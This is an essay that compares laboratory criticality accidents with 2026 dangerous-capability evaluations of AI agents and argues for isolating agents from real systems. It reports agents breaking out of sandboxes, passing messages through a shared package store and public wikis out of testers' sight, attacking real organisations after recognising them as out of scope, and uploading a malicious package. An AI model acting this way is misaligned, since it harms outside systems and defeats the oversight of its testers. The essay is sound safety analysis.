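# Lessons from laboratory criticality accidents for running dangerous capability evaluations

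## Background: critical experiments and tests of dangerous AI capabilities

A criticality accident is a nuclear chain reaction that starts or grows unintentionally. Sixty such accidents are on record between 1945 and 1999, excluding those in large power reactors. More than half happened in laboratories that were deliberately bringing uranium or plutonium close to a chain reaction to measure how close it was. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. Developers and outside testers often run these evaluations before a model's release. In both activities, people have to produce some of the hazard to learn how large it is.

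### How a chain reaction grows

Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are fissile, so a slow neutron striking one of their nuclei can split it. This splitting, or fission, releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape the material or are absorbed without causing fission. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fission neutrons that one neutron produces during its life in the system. If k is below 1, the system is subcritical and every chain of fissions dies out. If k is exactly 1, the system is critical and the reaction sustains itself. If k is above 1, the system is supercritical and the fission rate climbs. A sudden, unintended climb in the fission rate is called an excursion.

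How fast the rate climbs depends on a small minority of the neutrons. Nearly all neutrons are prompt, meaning they leave at the moment of fission. Fewer than one in a hundred are delayed, coming seconds or minutes later from the radioactive decay of the fragments. As long as the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going, the rate can rise slowly enough for a shutdown device to act. Once the prompt neutrons alone are enough to bring k to 1, the system is prompt critical, and the delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast the rate rises.

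*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) gives computed histories for neutron lifetimes from a ten-thousandth of a second, typical of solutions, down to a hundred-millionth of a second, typical of solid metal. If prompt neutrons alone give a k of 1.001 in metal, each generation is only 0.1% larger than the one before. But ten thousand generations pass in a ten-thousandth of a second, so the fission rate grows about 22,000-fold before a falling control rod can move appreciably.

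What ends the burst is the material's own response to heat. It expands, or boils, or fills with tiny gas bubbles, so more neutrons escape and k drops. In the simplest model, reactivity (a measure of how far the system stands above or below critical) falls in proportion to the energy released:

Δk(t) = Δk₀ − bE(t)

Here Δk₀ is the reactivity at the start, E(t) is the energy released up to time t, and b is a constant of the system. A fast metal system that starts a distance Δkₚ above prompt critical finishes about the same distance below it, so its reactivity falls by about 2Δkₚ. This fall equals bE, so the burst energy is about 2Δkₚ/b, and doubling the overshoot Δkₚ doubles the energy. For large overshoots, the energy grows faster than this. In Godiva, a uranium-metal assembly at Los Alamos, expansion began to lag behind the heating, and the energy then grew with the square and eventually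 the cube of the overshoot.

After the first burst, a solution can cool, lose its bubbles and go critical again. At a small fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999, the reaction continued on and off for 20 hours, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*.

### Reflectors, bodies and doses

Anything that changes how many neutrons escape will change k. Adding fissile material or gathering the same material into a more compact shape raises k. So does placing a reflector, a material that sends escaping neutrons back, around the outside. The human body is a fairly good reflector because it is mostly water.

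A criticality accident killed three people at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium and uranium plant in the Urals, on 2 January 1958. After finishing a measurement on a tank of uranium solution, a small team was supposed to drain all of the solution through a line into small bottles, whose shape keeps it subcritical. They filled some of the bottles, judged that what remained in the tank was far below critical, and decided to skip the rest of the tedious draining by unbolting the tank and pouring. When three of them lifted the tank, their bodies reflected neutrons into the solution and the movement changed the liquid's shape, which took the system past prompt critical. They saw a flash, and solution hit the ceiling.

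A person's dose from such a burst can be given in rad or rem. The rad measures the energy radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. The rem adjusts that figure for the kind of radiation, because neutrons do more damage than gamma rays for the same energy. Several hundred rem to the whole body at once is often fatal. The accident reports mostly give doses in rad, and the cases McLaughlin and colleagues describe provide a rough scale of their effects.

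| Accident | Estimated dose, in rad or equivalent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, January 1958 (three people) | about 6,000 | death in five to six days |
| Mayak, April 1957 | about 3,000 | death after 12 days |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | 1,600 to 2,000 | death after 82 days |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | 600 to 1,000 | death after 210 days |
| Mayak, March 1953 | about 1,000 | severe radiation sickness, loss of both legs, death 35 years later |
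| Mayak, January 1958 (a fourth person, 2.5 metres away) | about 600 | acute radiation sickness, blindness some years later |
| Mayak, April 1957 (five people) | 300 or more | temporary radiation sickness, recovery |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | 100 to 450 | almost three months in hospital |

The relationship between dose and outcome is only approximate. The man who received 1,000 rad in 1953 outlived people who received smaller doses, probably because the radiation fell unevenly on his body. All of these figures are also reconstructions.

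Distance is the most important factor in how much harm a criticality accident does to a person. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper by the Education Committee of the American Nuclear Society's Nuclear Criticality Safety Division, gives the dose one foot from a burst of 10¹⁷ fissions as about 20,000 rad. In the plant accidents, those who died had stood within about a metre, and people up to about five metres away received serious but survivable doses. The effect off site is usually slight. Of the roughly 200 residents evacuated around Tokaimura, about nine in ten received less than 0.5 rem and none received more than 2.5 rem.

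### Laboratories that approach the threshold and plants that must not

A critical experiment deliberately brings fissile material to or near criticality to take measurements. Staff at plants that dissolve, purify and store fissile material need the results to know how much they can safely put in a given vessel. Mayak's staff had set up their apparatus for this reason. They had been estimating their vessels' limits by calculation, and the plant had already had two accidents.

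In a plant, criticality must never happen, so managers rely on physical limits, such as vessels too narrow to hold a critical shape, and on rules about quantities. The operators are usually not experts in the physics, and they may work within arm's reach of the material. Staff at a critical-experiment laboratory usually are experts, and because they expect criticality, they are meant to run the dangerous part from behind shielding or from a distance. Two Los Alamos scientists died after excursions in 1945 and 1946, before this became the practice.

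McLaughlin and five co-authors make this distinction in their review of criticality accidents, often cited by its report number, LA-13638. They count 22 process accidents, which happened in plants, and 38 accidents in research reactors and critical experiments. Of the 38, five happened in working reactors and 33 in critical facilities, where the assembly itself was the object of study. The review, by three Americans and three Russians, is the third version of a Los Alamos survey that William Stratton first issued in 1967. It added 19 Russian accidents and one Japanese one to the earlier list. The team was about to print it in September 1999 when the Tokaimura accident happened, and delayed it to include that case.

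The sorting involves some judgement. The 1958 Mayak accident is classed as a process accident, even though it killed experimenters handling an experimental vessel, because they had finished the measurement and were emptying the vessel.

The 22 process accidents killed nine people. The 38 accidents involving reactors or critical experiments killed 12, three of them at SL-1, a small working reactor in Idaho. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were each having about one process accident a year, but from the middle of that decade the rate fell to about one in ten years. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* attributes the fall to better vessels, specialist safety staff and more attention from management. Accidents in the second group also became less frequent, with 34 of the 38 happening before 1970, though a drop in the number of experiments may explain part of this.

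As of October 2020, the NCSD Education Committee knew of no criticality accident anywhere after 1999, and of none in the United States after 1978. These dates reflect only reported accidents, and an operator can keep such an event quiet. World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* recounts that the Shika 1 power reactor in Japan went critical for 15 minutes during an inspection in June 1999, and that the event came to light only later. LA-13638 would have left it out anyway, since it does not cover large power reactors.

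Another limit of the review, for anyone looking for rules about testing, is that its formal list of lessons draws only on the 22 plant accidents, so lessons for experimenters have to come from the individual accounts. The review also calls the process of drawing these lessons subjective, because investigators seldom recorded what the operators had been thinking. It nevertheless states firmly that every plant accident had several causes, that human action was the dominant one, and that equipment failure alone explained none of the accidents.

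### What a dangerous capability evaluation is

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Two biology studies illustrate why the pathway matters. In one, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, model access had no significant effect on whether they could complete the multi-stage work. Musheno also separates capability from alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, since even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if a criminal uses it.

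Computer intrusion is easier to test realistically because it takes place entirely on computers. These tests usually evaluate an agent, an AI model that has tools and can take many steps toward a goal by itself. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run. A surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to select its next action. *Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that works on them, which may be an agent, and a scorer that grades the outcome.

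The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, an environment meant to confine what the agent can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the evaluation framework sits outside the sandbox, where the model also runs, and sends in each command the model requests. AISI grades isolation separately on which tools the agent has, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the agent can contact over a network, and a sandbox can be strict on one of these and open on another.

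A common task is a capture-the-flag challenge, borrowed from the training of human security experts. Testers give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that a piece of secret information (the flag) is on another machine on the network, and let it choose its method, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A worked example in AISI's guide to Inspect gives the agent a command line, a to-do list and three attempts, and an automated scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag. This scoring takes little effort and leaves little room for argument, but it does not check how the agent obtained the flag, so an agent that did so in an unintended way would get the same mark. Larger tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

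Testers repeat each task because a model may fail one time and succeed the next. Google DeepMind ran each of its challenges ten times and counted it as solved if at least one run succeeded, according to Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*. An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten on average would solve a challenge under this rule about 65 percent of the time. The rule suits tests meant to find the upper limit of what a model can do. Repeating tasks also produces many runs, which give rare behaviour many chances to appear. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to check.

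Developers do much of this testing themselves. They also hire companies such as Irregular, which builds test environments and helps run them, and give access to independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for their governments. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they now had days for testing, down from weeks.

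### Why testers remove the safeguards

A publicly released model is normally trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, detect and block dangerous use. With these protections on, a low score in a hacking test could mean that the model lacks the skill or that a filter stopped it from showing the skill. In the second case, anyone who got around the filter could use the model's full ability. Developers need to know which explanation is correct before they can decide how strong the filter has to be.

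Testers remove protections to differing degrees. In its July statement on a security incident, OpenAI (2026) said it estimates "maximal cyber capabilities" by running models without the classifiers that guard its public products. The models in that test were also less likely to refuse. Anthropic sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack safety training, but in other tests it removes the filters and keeps the training. In September 2026, it described running without cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. AISI went further in the tests described in its *Incident Report* and left the agents connected to the internet, because a capable human attacker would have access to it.

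The reasoning is sound for measurement. The result is an estimate of what the model could do at its most capable, and is of little use for predicting how the public version will behave. But testers remove a layer of protection just as they instruct the model to attack something. Anthropic concedes that the practice is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, so safety then depends on the sandbox, the instructions and the people watching.

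In 2026, several tests of dangerous AI capabilities reached real systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. By September, Anthropic had counted four intrusions by Claude models. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a further case in which one of its models exploited a real website that happened to share a name with a fictional target. Decades earlier, nuclear laboratories had written rules in response to their own series of accidents. The question is which of those rules would also keep an AI agent within its test, and which depend on properties of fissile material that an agent does not share.

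## How a test of an AI agent differs from a critical experiment

Borrowing a rule from nuclear laboratories makes sense only if AI evaluations can go wrong for similar reasons. The argument that they can has four premises, some stronger than others.

### The argument for the comparison

A critical experiment, by definition, approaches a hazardous threshold in order to measure it. A test of hacking ability is similar, because the skill being measured is the same one that would do damage if the agent used it on a real system. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argued in July 2026, as Axios reported, that a smart misaligned model would cause harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. The comparison is weaker for a written test of biological knowledge, where a high score harms nobody by itself.

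The thresholds also differ. Whether k has reached 1 is a physical fact about an assembly. For AI, the CSIS explainer uses "gate" to mean the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The same model may make a harm feasible for a well-equipped organisation but leave it far out of reach for a novice, so evaluators have to choose which harm and actor define the threshold, as well as find where it lies.

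The next premise is that nobody knows beforehand exactly where the threshold lies. In 1951, staff at Hanford, a plutonium site in Washington State, were trying to establish how much plutonium solution would go critical in various containers when an excursion occurred. Anthropic similarly says it tests models before release because their capabilities are still unknown.

Results in both fields also depend on the exact setup on the day. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, small changes caused excursions in 1954, when a neutron-absorbing cylinder came loose and tipped over, and in 1968, when an air bubble shifted in a connecting line and apparently let extra uranium solution into a sphere. An AI model's performance and conduct vary with its prompt, its tools, the software around it and the time it has. In the OpenAI incident, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that had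 unintentionally received an impossible task, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The weakest premise of the comparison is that experts run both kinds of test under time pressure. Evaluators do complain of it. Axios found that they have only days for some tests, and that they often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage cap. But McLaughlin and colleagues discuss timetables and Cold War production quotas to explain accidents in plants, and they make no general finding that experts ran critical experiments under time pressure.

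Even if we discount that premise, the argument supports the modest conclusion that a small error in the set-up can turn a measurement into an accident, and that people who have had many such accidents may have worked out useful precautions. Five differences between a critical experiment and a test of an AI agent could affect whether a given precaution works on an agent.

### Five differences

Fissile material has no goal, so a flaw in a critical assembly causes trouble only through chance or human error, while an agent may go looking for flaws. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but the agents found that they could see each other's activity in a shared store of software packages and used the store as a message board. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a much simpler case, in which an agent doing a basic capture-the-flag exercise tried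 to break out of its virtual machine because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind it. Such behavior undermines any safety case that relies on multiplying small probabilities, because two unlikely faults that would seldom coincide by chance can be combined deliberately by an agent that would gain from doing so.

How hard an agent searches for a way out of its sandbox depends on the model. Anthropic built simulated tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

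In pursuing goals, an AI agent resembles the plant operator more than the plutonium. The workers at Tokaimura poured their solution into the wrong vessel, apparently because the tap on the approved one was too close to the floor to fill bottles easily. The nuclear record therefore contains evidence about how people pursuing a goal treat inconvenient rules.

Critical experiments and tests of AI agents also differ in predictability. McLaughlin and colleagues found no new physical phenomena in the 22 plant accidents. They roughly reconstructed 21 of the accidents and judged that 18 agreed credibly with the known conditions for criticality. The other three appeared to involve too little fissile material, which neutron reflection or uncertain records could explain. Six weeks after the fatal Los Alamos accident of August 1945, staff reran the experiment to work out the dose, and the rerun produced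 about 60% as many fissions as the original.

AI investigators can also rerun an accident, by restarting the model from a chosen point in its transcript. Anthropic did this with an internal research model that had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in most of the reruns the model continued attacking. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits, and its investigators could find no single root cause for the worst case. A competent physicist could have told staff at the Tokaimura company what would happen, although known physics was of little use to the staff themselves, who had a weak grasp of criticality at every level. No one can yet reliably predict what an agent will do.

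The harm also falls on different people. McLaughlin and colleagues liken a criticality accident to a small bench-top chemical explosion, which endangers workers more than the public. The Tokaimura accident, on a small site inside a town, was the first at a plant to give outsiders a measurable dose. An agent that escapes a test leaves the testers unhurt and harms people who never agreed to take part. An evaluator who cuts corners therefore puts other people's systems at risk, without the personal danger that an experimenter beside an assembly faced. The people affected may not even know about the harm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, and another intrusion, from January 2026, came to light only in August.

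Many excursions ended without human intervention because of how the fissile material responded to heat. In 1963 and 1964, researchers in Idaho twice tried to destroy a reactor core with extremely fast power rises and failed. As the fuel heated up, its uranium-238 absorbed more neutrons, and some local boiling helped to stop the reaction. An AI agent has no such physical limit. The runs in the four Claude incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and access to one system can help an agent get into the next. A run ends when the agent finishes, reaches a set limit, or stops on its own. The reruns show how little testers can rely on the agent to stop itself. Even in criticality accidents, though, physical limits cap the size of a burst but don't necessarily limit how long the accident lasts. The long reaction at Tokaimura stopped only after workers removed the cooling water around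 the vessel.

Finally, a critical-experiment team normally tested one assembly at a time, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack, and about 1,200 of them communicated. More runs make a rare failure more likely to occur. In Anthropic's July review, six of the 141,006 runs had broken into real organisations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory doing one run a day would wait more than 60 years on average for a case. But the six runs came from a few faulty environments, and the rate in those was far higher.

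Agents running together can also do things that none could do alone. METR found that the OpenAI agents reached some milestones only by cooperating, often because some ran experiments that might have made them fail their own task but gave the others information. Similarly, McLaughlin and colleagues warn that vessels that are each safely subcritical can go critical as a group if enough neutrons pass between them. Their warning comes from plants, however, so the experience most relevant to large numbers of agents may come from outside the critical-experiment laboratories.

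### Whether the environment or the model was at fault

How far the comparison holds also depends on what went wrong in 2026. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models mistook the real systems they met for part of the exercise. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model through the test). Security specialists already held similar views. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar recalled describing the OpenAI break-in as more a story of containment than of an attacker. Experts at IBM held that, under unusual conditions, the models had aggressively pursued goals people gave them and had not spontaneously decided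 to attack.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September), Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, because the claim rested only on what they had written in their reasoning. It now judged their behaviour misaligned because it showed biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning meant that a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify what it was doing, and recklessness meant that it was ready to keep working at the task even if that could cause harm.

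The evidence came largely from editing the transcripts and rerunning the models. When investigators made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results one at a time, without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised its target as a real company and assumed that the company was in scope. It went ahead far less often after investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

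A further experiment compared models on the same kind of task, a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. A gap that large is hard to attribute to the environment. The absolute rates are less informative, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because models that dismissed the setting as a simulation were right. The results for Opus 4.7 show that the environment also matters, since the same model behaved better when it had better information. Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but says the error exposed a second failure, in the models.

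Misconfiguration cannot explain every case from that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test where it took unauthorised actions. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway, although the environment also had faults, namely impossible tasks and a shared package store. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the incidents as all the same will lead to the wrong remedy.

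The September evidence makes it hard to blame the AI incidents on the environment alone, at least for Mythos 5. If the environment had been the only cause, the incidents would closely resemble the loose cylinder and the air bubble at Oak Ridge, and nuclear practice on preparing an experiment would apply fairly directly. Unlike uranium, an AI agent can misbehave in a correctly built environment, and testers have to plan for that. But developers can also try to correct a fault in the model by training it differently, a remedy nuclear laboratories never had. Anthropic gave one version of Mythos 5 more exercises in respecting boundaries. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the final model. Evaluators often test models whose conduct nobody has yet established, so they cannot assume that such training has worked.

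### Criticism of nuclear analogies, and rival models

Most published criticism of nuclear analogies for AI concerns weapons and treaties. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a group of states could withhold, and that its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The first two objections hardly apply to laboratory safety, because a rule for running an experiment does not depend on keeping the technology from anyone else. The third has more force, because if capability rises by degrees, evaluators have no natural equivalent of k = 1 at which to stop.

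An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says the nuclear analogy offers some lessons but the differences matter more, mainly because AI development is spread over so many firms and countries. It recommends studying controls on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons instead. Participants in a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS (2026), added that the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons are comparatively well understood. This second objection does apply in the laboratory, where the difficulty is predicting what an agent will do.

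*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, gives the fullest defence of comparing AI with nuclear technology. Hatz accepts that the two fields differ greatly, but argues that comparing them can still supply useful concepts and cautionary lessons. She counts finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI as one such lesson. This is fair, but it sets a low bar, because we can learn something from almost any comparison if its failures count too. The comparison with critical experiments needs to go further and identify particular precautions that would work.

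Biosafety is an alternative to the nuclear model. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* considers whether building parts of a dangerous AI capability to learn how to detect it resembles gain-of-function research, in which biologists give an organism new abilities. In some ways, a pathogen is more like an AI agent than plutonium is, because it can infect people who had no part in the experiment, may leak unnoticed, and can keep spreading. But an evaluation usually measures an ability that training has already produced, so the gain-of-function label fits the training better than the test. Biosafety rules also share the main gap in the nuclear rules, which is that they deal with hazards that do not make plans.

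Authorised penetration testing, in which a client hires experts to break into its own systems, does deal with an intelligent searcher. The client and the testers agree in advance on rules of engagement, which set out the permitted targets and methods. Practitioners who use AI agents for this work told Axios that they had to add such rules, and also to stop the agents from constantly hunting for flags, which are planted as targets in exercises but do not exist in real systems. They advise treating an agent as an insider threat, limiting its permissions and logging everything it does. Penetration testing is probably a closer model for running a cyber evaluation than any nuclear laboratory.

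Penetration testing is an imperfect analogy because it measures something different. A client hires testers whose competence it trusts to learn about its own defences, while an evaluator builds the defences to learn about the agent. Human testers also have contracts and reputations to lose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the limits of their task and ignored them, which supports the advice in XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* to back written rules with technical controls that enforce the scope.

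## Keeping people and outside systems out of reach

XBOW advises backing written rules with technical controls but doesn't say which control should come first. Los Alamos faced a similar question after two of its physicists died in critical experiments nine months apart, and it moved people a quarter of a mile away from the material. We can test that decision because the accident record gives a rough position for everyone who died. The equivalent precaution for an AI agent is to isolate it so that it cannot reach real systems. In July 2026, one group of testers had deliberately left out that isolation.

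### Two deaths with the same core

On the evening of 21 August 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core by hand. The bricks formed a reflector, and each one brought the core closer to criticality. As he moved the last brick over the top, the neutron counters showed that it would take the assembly past critical. He pulled his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the centre of the stack, taking the assembly past prompt critical. Daghlian quickly pushed the brick off and took the stack apart. By then he had received about 510 rem. An Army guard in the building, who had no part in the experiment, received about 50 rem.

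McLaughlin and colleagues give 28 days for how long Daghlian lived after the accident, while Atlas Obscura's *The Nuclear 'Demon Core' That Killed Two Scientists* (2018) gives 25. The usual date for his death is 15 September 1945, which makes 25 days correct.

On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin, a Canadian physicist, was showing several people how to bring the same core close to criticality with a different reflector, a beryllium shell in two halves. He lowered the upper half with his left hand, his thumb in an opening at the top. One edge touched the lower half, and he propped up the opposite edge with the tip of a screwdriver so that some neutrons could escape through the gap. He had done this in many earlier experiments, but this time his hand slipped and the gap closed.

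Slotin died nine days later. The eight people in the room, including him, received about 2,100, 360, 250, 160, 110, 65, 47 and 37 rem.

The number of fissions in a burst is a poor guide to how badly it will hurt someone. Slotin's dose was four times Daghlian's, although his burst was smaller, with about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions against 10¹⁶. Slotin was also better placed to separate the parts. McLaughlin and colleagues think he did so in perhaps less than half a second, whereas Daghlian's assembly may have stayed together for several seconds.

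Slotin's colleagues had already had two warnings. On 6 June 1945, three people at Los Alamos were raising the water level around a stack of uranium when it went critical earlier than they expected, probably because water had leaked into the box holding the metal. The experiment had no scram (emergency shutdown), and the valves for filling and draining the tank were 15 feet apart. Bringing the system back below critical took five or ten seconds. Two of the three people received 66 rep, an older unit close to the rad, and the third received 7.4.

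The second warning was Daghlian's death. Atlas Obscura recounts that it did not deter his colleagues, who within nine months had a new way of bringing the core close to criticality. The new method used a different reflector, but the experimenter still held part of it above the core by hand, as Daghlian had, so in both accidents a slip of the hand pushed the assembly further past critical. A support that made the part fall away from the core could have prevented both deaths. It would not have prevented an accident caused by a leaking box, though, and after three different mistakes in a year, nobody could be confident of foreseeing the next one.

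### A quarter of a mile

The hand experiments stopped after Slotin's accident. Los Alamos did its critical experiments at Pajarito Site, where operators came to run them from a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) away, a practice called remote handling. Hugh Paxton, who worked there in the early decades, recalled in his foreword to McLaughlin and colleagues that at the first accidental burst the person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!" Because of the distance, neither that burst nor the later ones had any consequence for the operators. Paxton still thought the staff should have avoided the errors that caused the bursts, and the staff circulated accounts of each accident to discourage a repeat.

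The best-documented cases involve Godiva, a uranium assembly with which staff deliberately produced short, intense bursts of neutrons. It produced well over 1,000 bursts safely. On 3 February 1954, while preparing for a planned burst, the operators apparently added reactivity by mistake before the chain reaction had started. The resulting burst was about six times the usual size. It warped one piece of uranium and bent or broke several steel supports, but nobody received any radiation.

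On 12 February 1957, the staff had moved a large mass of graphite and polyethylene close to Godiva to irradiate it. Either they underestimated how many neutrons the material would reflect, or the material slumped towards the assembly. The burst was about 12 times the usual size and produced some 40 times as many fissions as the one that killed Slotin. It badly oxidised and warped the uranium and brought the centre close to melting. Repair was impractical, so Los Alamos built a replacement. The operators received no significant dose, which McLaughlin and colleagues credit to the distance between the reactor and the control room.

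The protection follows from geometry. Radiation from a small source spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius, so the dose falls with the square of the distance:

D(r) = D₁ / r²

Here D₁ is the dose at 1 metre and r is the distance in metres. Suppose a burst gives someone standing 1 metre away 2,000 rem, which would almost certainly kill them. The dose would be 20 rem at 10 metres and 2,000 divided by 160,000, or 0.0125 rem, at 400 metres, before air and shielding reduce it further.

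The formula treats the assembly as a point and ignores scattered radiation, so it is only approximate at close range. Slotin's dose was about 57 times the smallest in the room. If distance had been the only difference, the person with the smallest dose would have been about seven and a half times as far from the core as Slotin.

Distance protects people even when no one notices the excursion or reacts to it. Daghlian and Slotin both died even though they noticed at once and reacted quickly. The Godiva operators made comparable mistakes, but they were working at a distance, so the accidents damaged equipment without injuring them.

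### Where the dead were standing

Two accidents at one laboratory are weak evidence for a rule, but McLaughlin and colleagues describe the eight accidents, out of 38 in reactors and critical experiments, that caused all 12 deaths.

| Accident | Deaths | Where the people who died were |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 | 1 | stacking the reflector by hand |
| Los Alamos, 1946 | 1 | holding half of the reflector |
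| Vinca, Yugoslavia, 1958 | 1 | with five others at an unshielded assembly |
| SL-1, Idaho, 1961 | 3 | at the reactor, working on its control rods |
| Chelyabinsk-70, Soviet Union, 1968 | 2 | about 0.5 and 1.7 metres from the assembly |
| Kurchatov Institute, Soviet Union, 1971 | 2 | in the assembly room, one of them close to the tank |
| Buenos Aires, Argentina, 1983 | 1 | in the reactor room, changing the fuel |
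| Sarov, Russia, 1997 | 1 | building the assembly by hand |

All 12 people who died were beside the assembly or in the same room, and none was at a remote control panel. The three at SL-1 were killed by a steam explosion rather than radiation, but they would also have lived had they been elsewhere. In the Buenos Aires accident, the operator in the reactor room received about 3,700 rad, while two people in the control room received about 35 rad each.

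The remote accidents include some of the largest, so small size does not explain the pattern. In 1968, a pulsed reactor at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland produced about 200 times as many fissions as Slotin's assembly and partly melted, but nobody was overexposed. At Livermore in California in 1963, about 15 kilograms of uranium burned inside a heavily shielded vault, and nobody in or near the building received more than 0.12 rem. In 1954, engineers in Idaho deliberately set off a violent power burst in a small reactor called BORAX-I before dismantling it. The burst released 135 megajoules instead of the predicted 80, and the steam explosion destroyed the reactor and threw fragments up to 200 feet. The site was remote and nobody was exposed, but a safety plan based only on the engineers' prediction would have failed.

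The tally covers only accidents, not experiments, so it cannot show whether remote handling makes an excursion less likely. Remote handling probably has no such effect. Los Alamos had eight more excursions in reactors and critical experiments after 1946, at least six of them under remote control, and none killed anyone. The record does support the narrower claim that the people killed in excursions are not those who were far away or well shielded.

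Remote handling also protects people only during the steps it covers. In 1997, an experimenter at Sarov was killed while stacking the parts of an assembly by hand. A machine there brought the two halves together while the staff stayed behind thick concrete, but each half still had to be stacked by hand. At Chelyabinsk-70, the machine could not lower the upper reflector remotely. In 1963, two men at Sarov received about 370 and 550 rem while adjusting a machine that they would have operated from behind a concrete wall during the experiment itself. Both survived. If a laboratory keeps people away only during the measurement, they are still in danger when they set up, repair and clear away the equipment.

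### What distance means for an agent

Radiation weakens with distance, but distance has no direct counterpart on a network. An agent that can reach one public website can usually reach most others just as easily, wherever their servers are. Unlike the Los Alamos staff, testers therefore cannot calculate a distance at which the remaining risk becomes negligible.

The closest substitute is isolation. Ideally, the agent has no network route to any real system, every target it can attack is a simulation, and it holds no passwords, keys or payment details that would work outside the test. Like the quarter of a mile, these measures limit the harm whether the tester wrote a bad prompt or the model ignored its instructions. After its own incident, AISI wrote that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

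Without the first measure, the other two lose most of their value. Simulated targets are of little help if real ones are also within reach, because an agent may confuse them. The most serious AISI case began when an agent apparently took a real software project for part of its exercise. Withholding credentials does not stop an agent that can get its own. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which Claude had no account with a public software library and looked for a way to register one. It failed to raise money for a phone number, eventually found a free email provider, and then uploaded a malicious package. The package ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners had it removed, about an hour after it appeared.

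A narrow route can be almost as risky as an open one. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Willison quotes, the OpenAI agents got out through the service that supplied them with software packages, one of the few outside connections OpenAI had allowed. Another group of OpenAI agents was working on a web research task with supposedly controlled access to the web. They discovered that public wikis let visitors write as well as read, and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. Whoever gave them access had presumably thought of the web only as something to read. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits, some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

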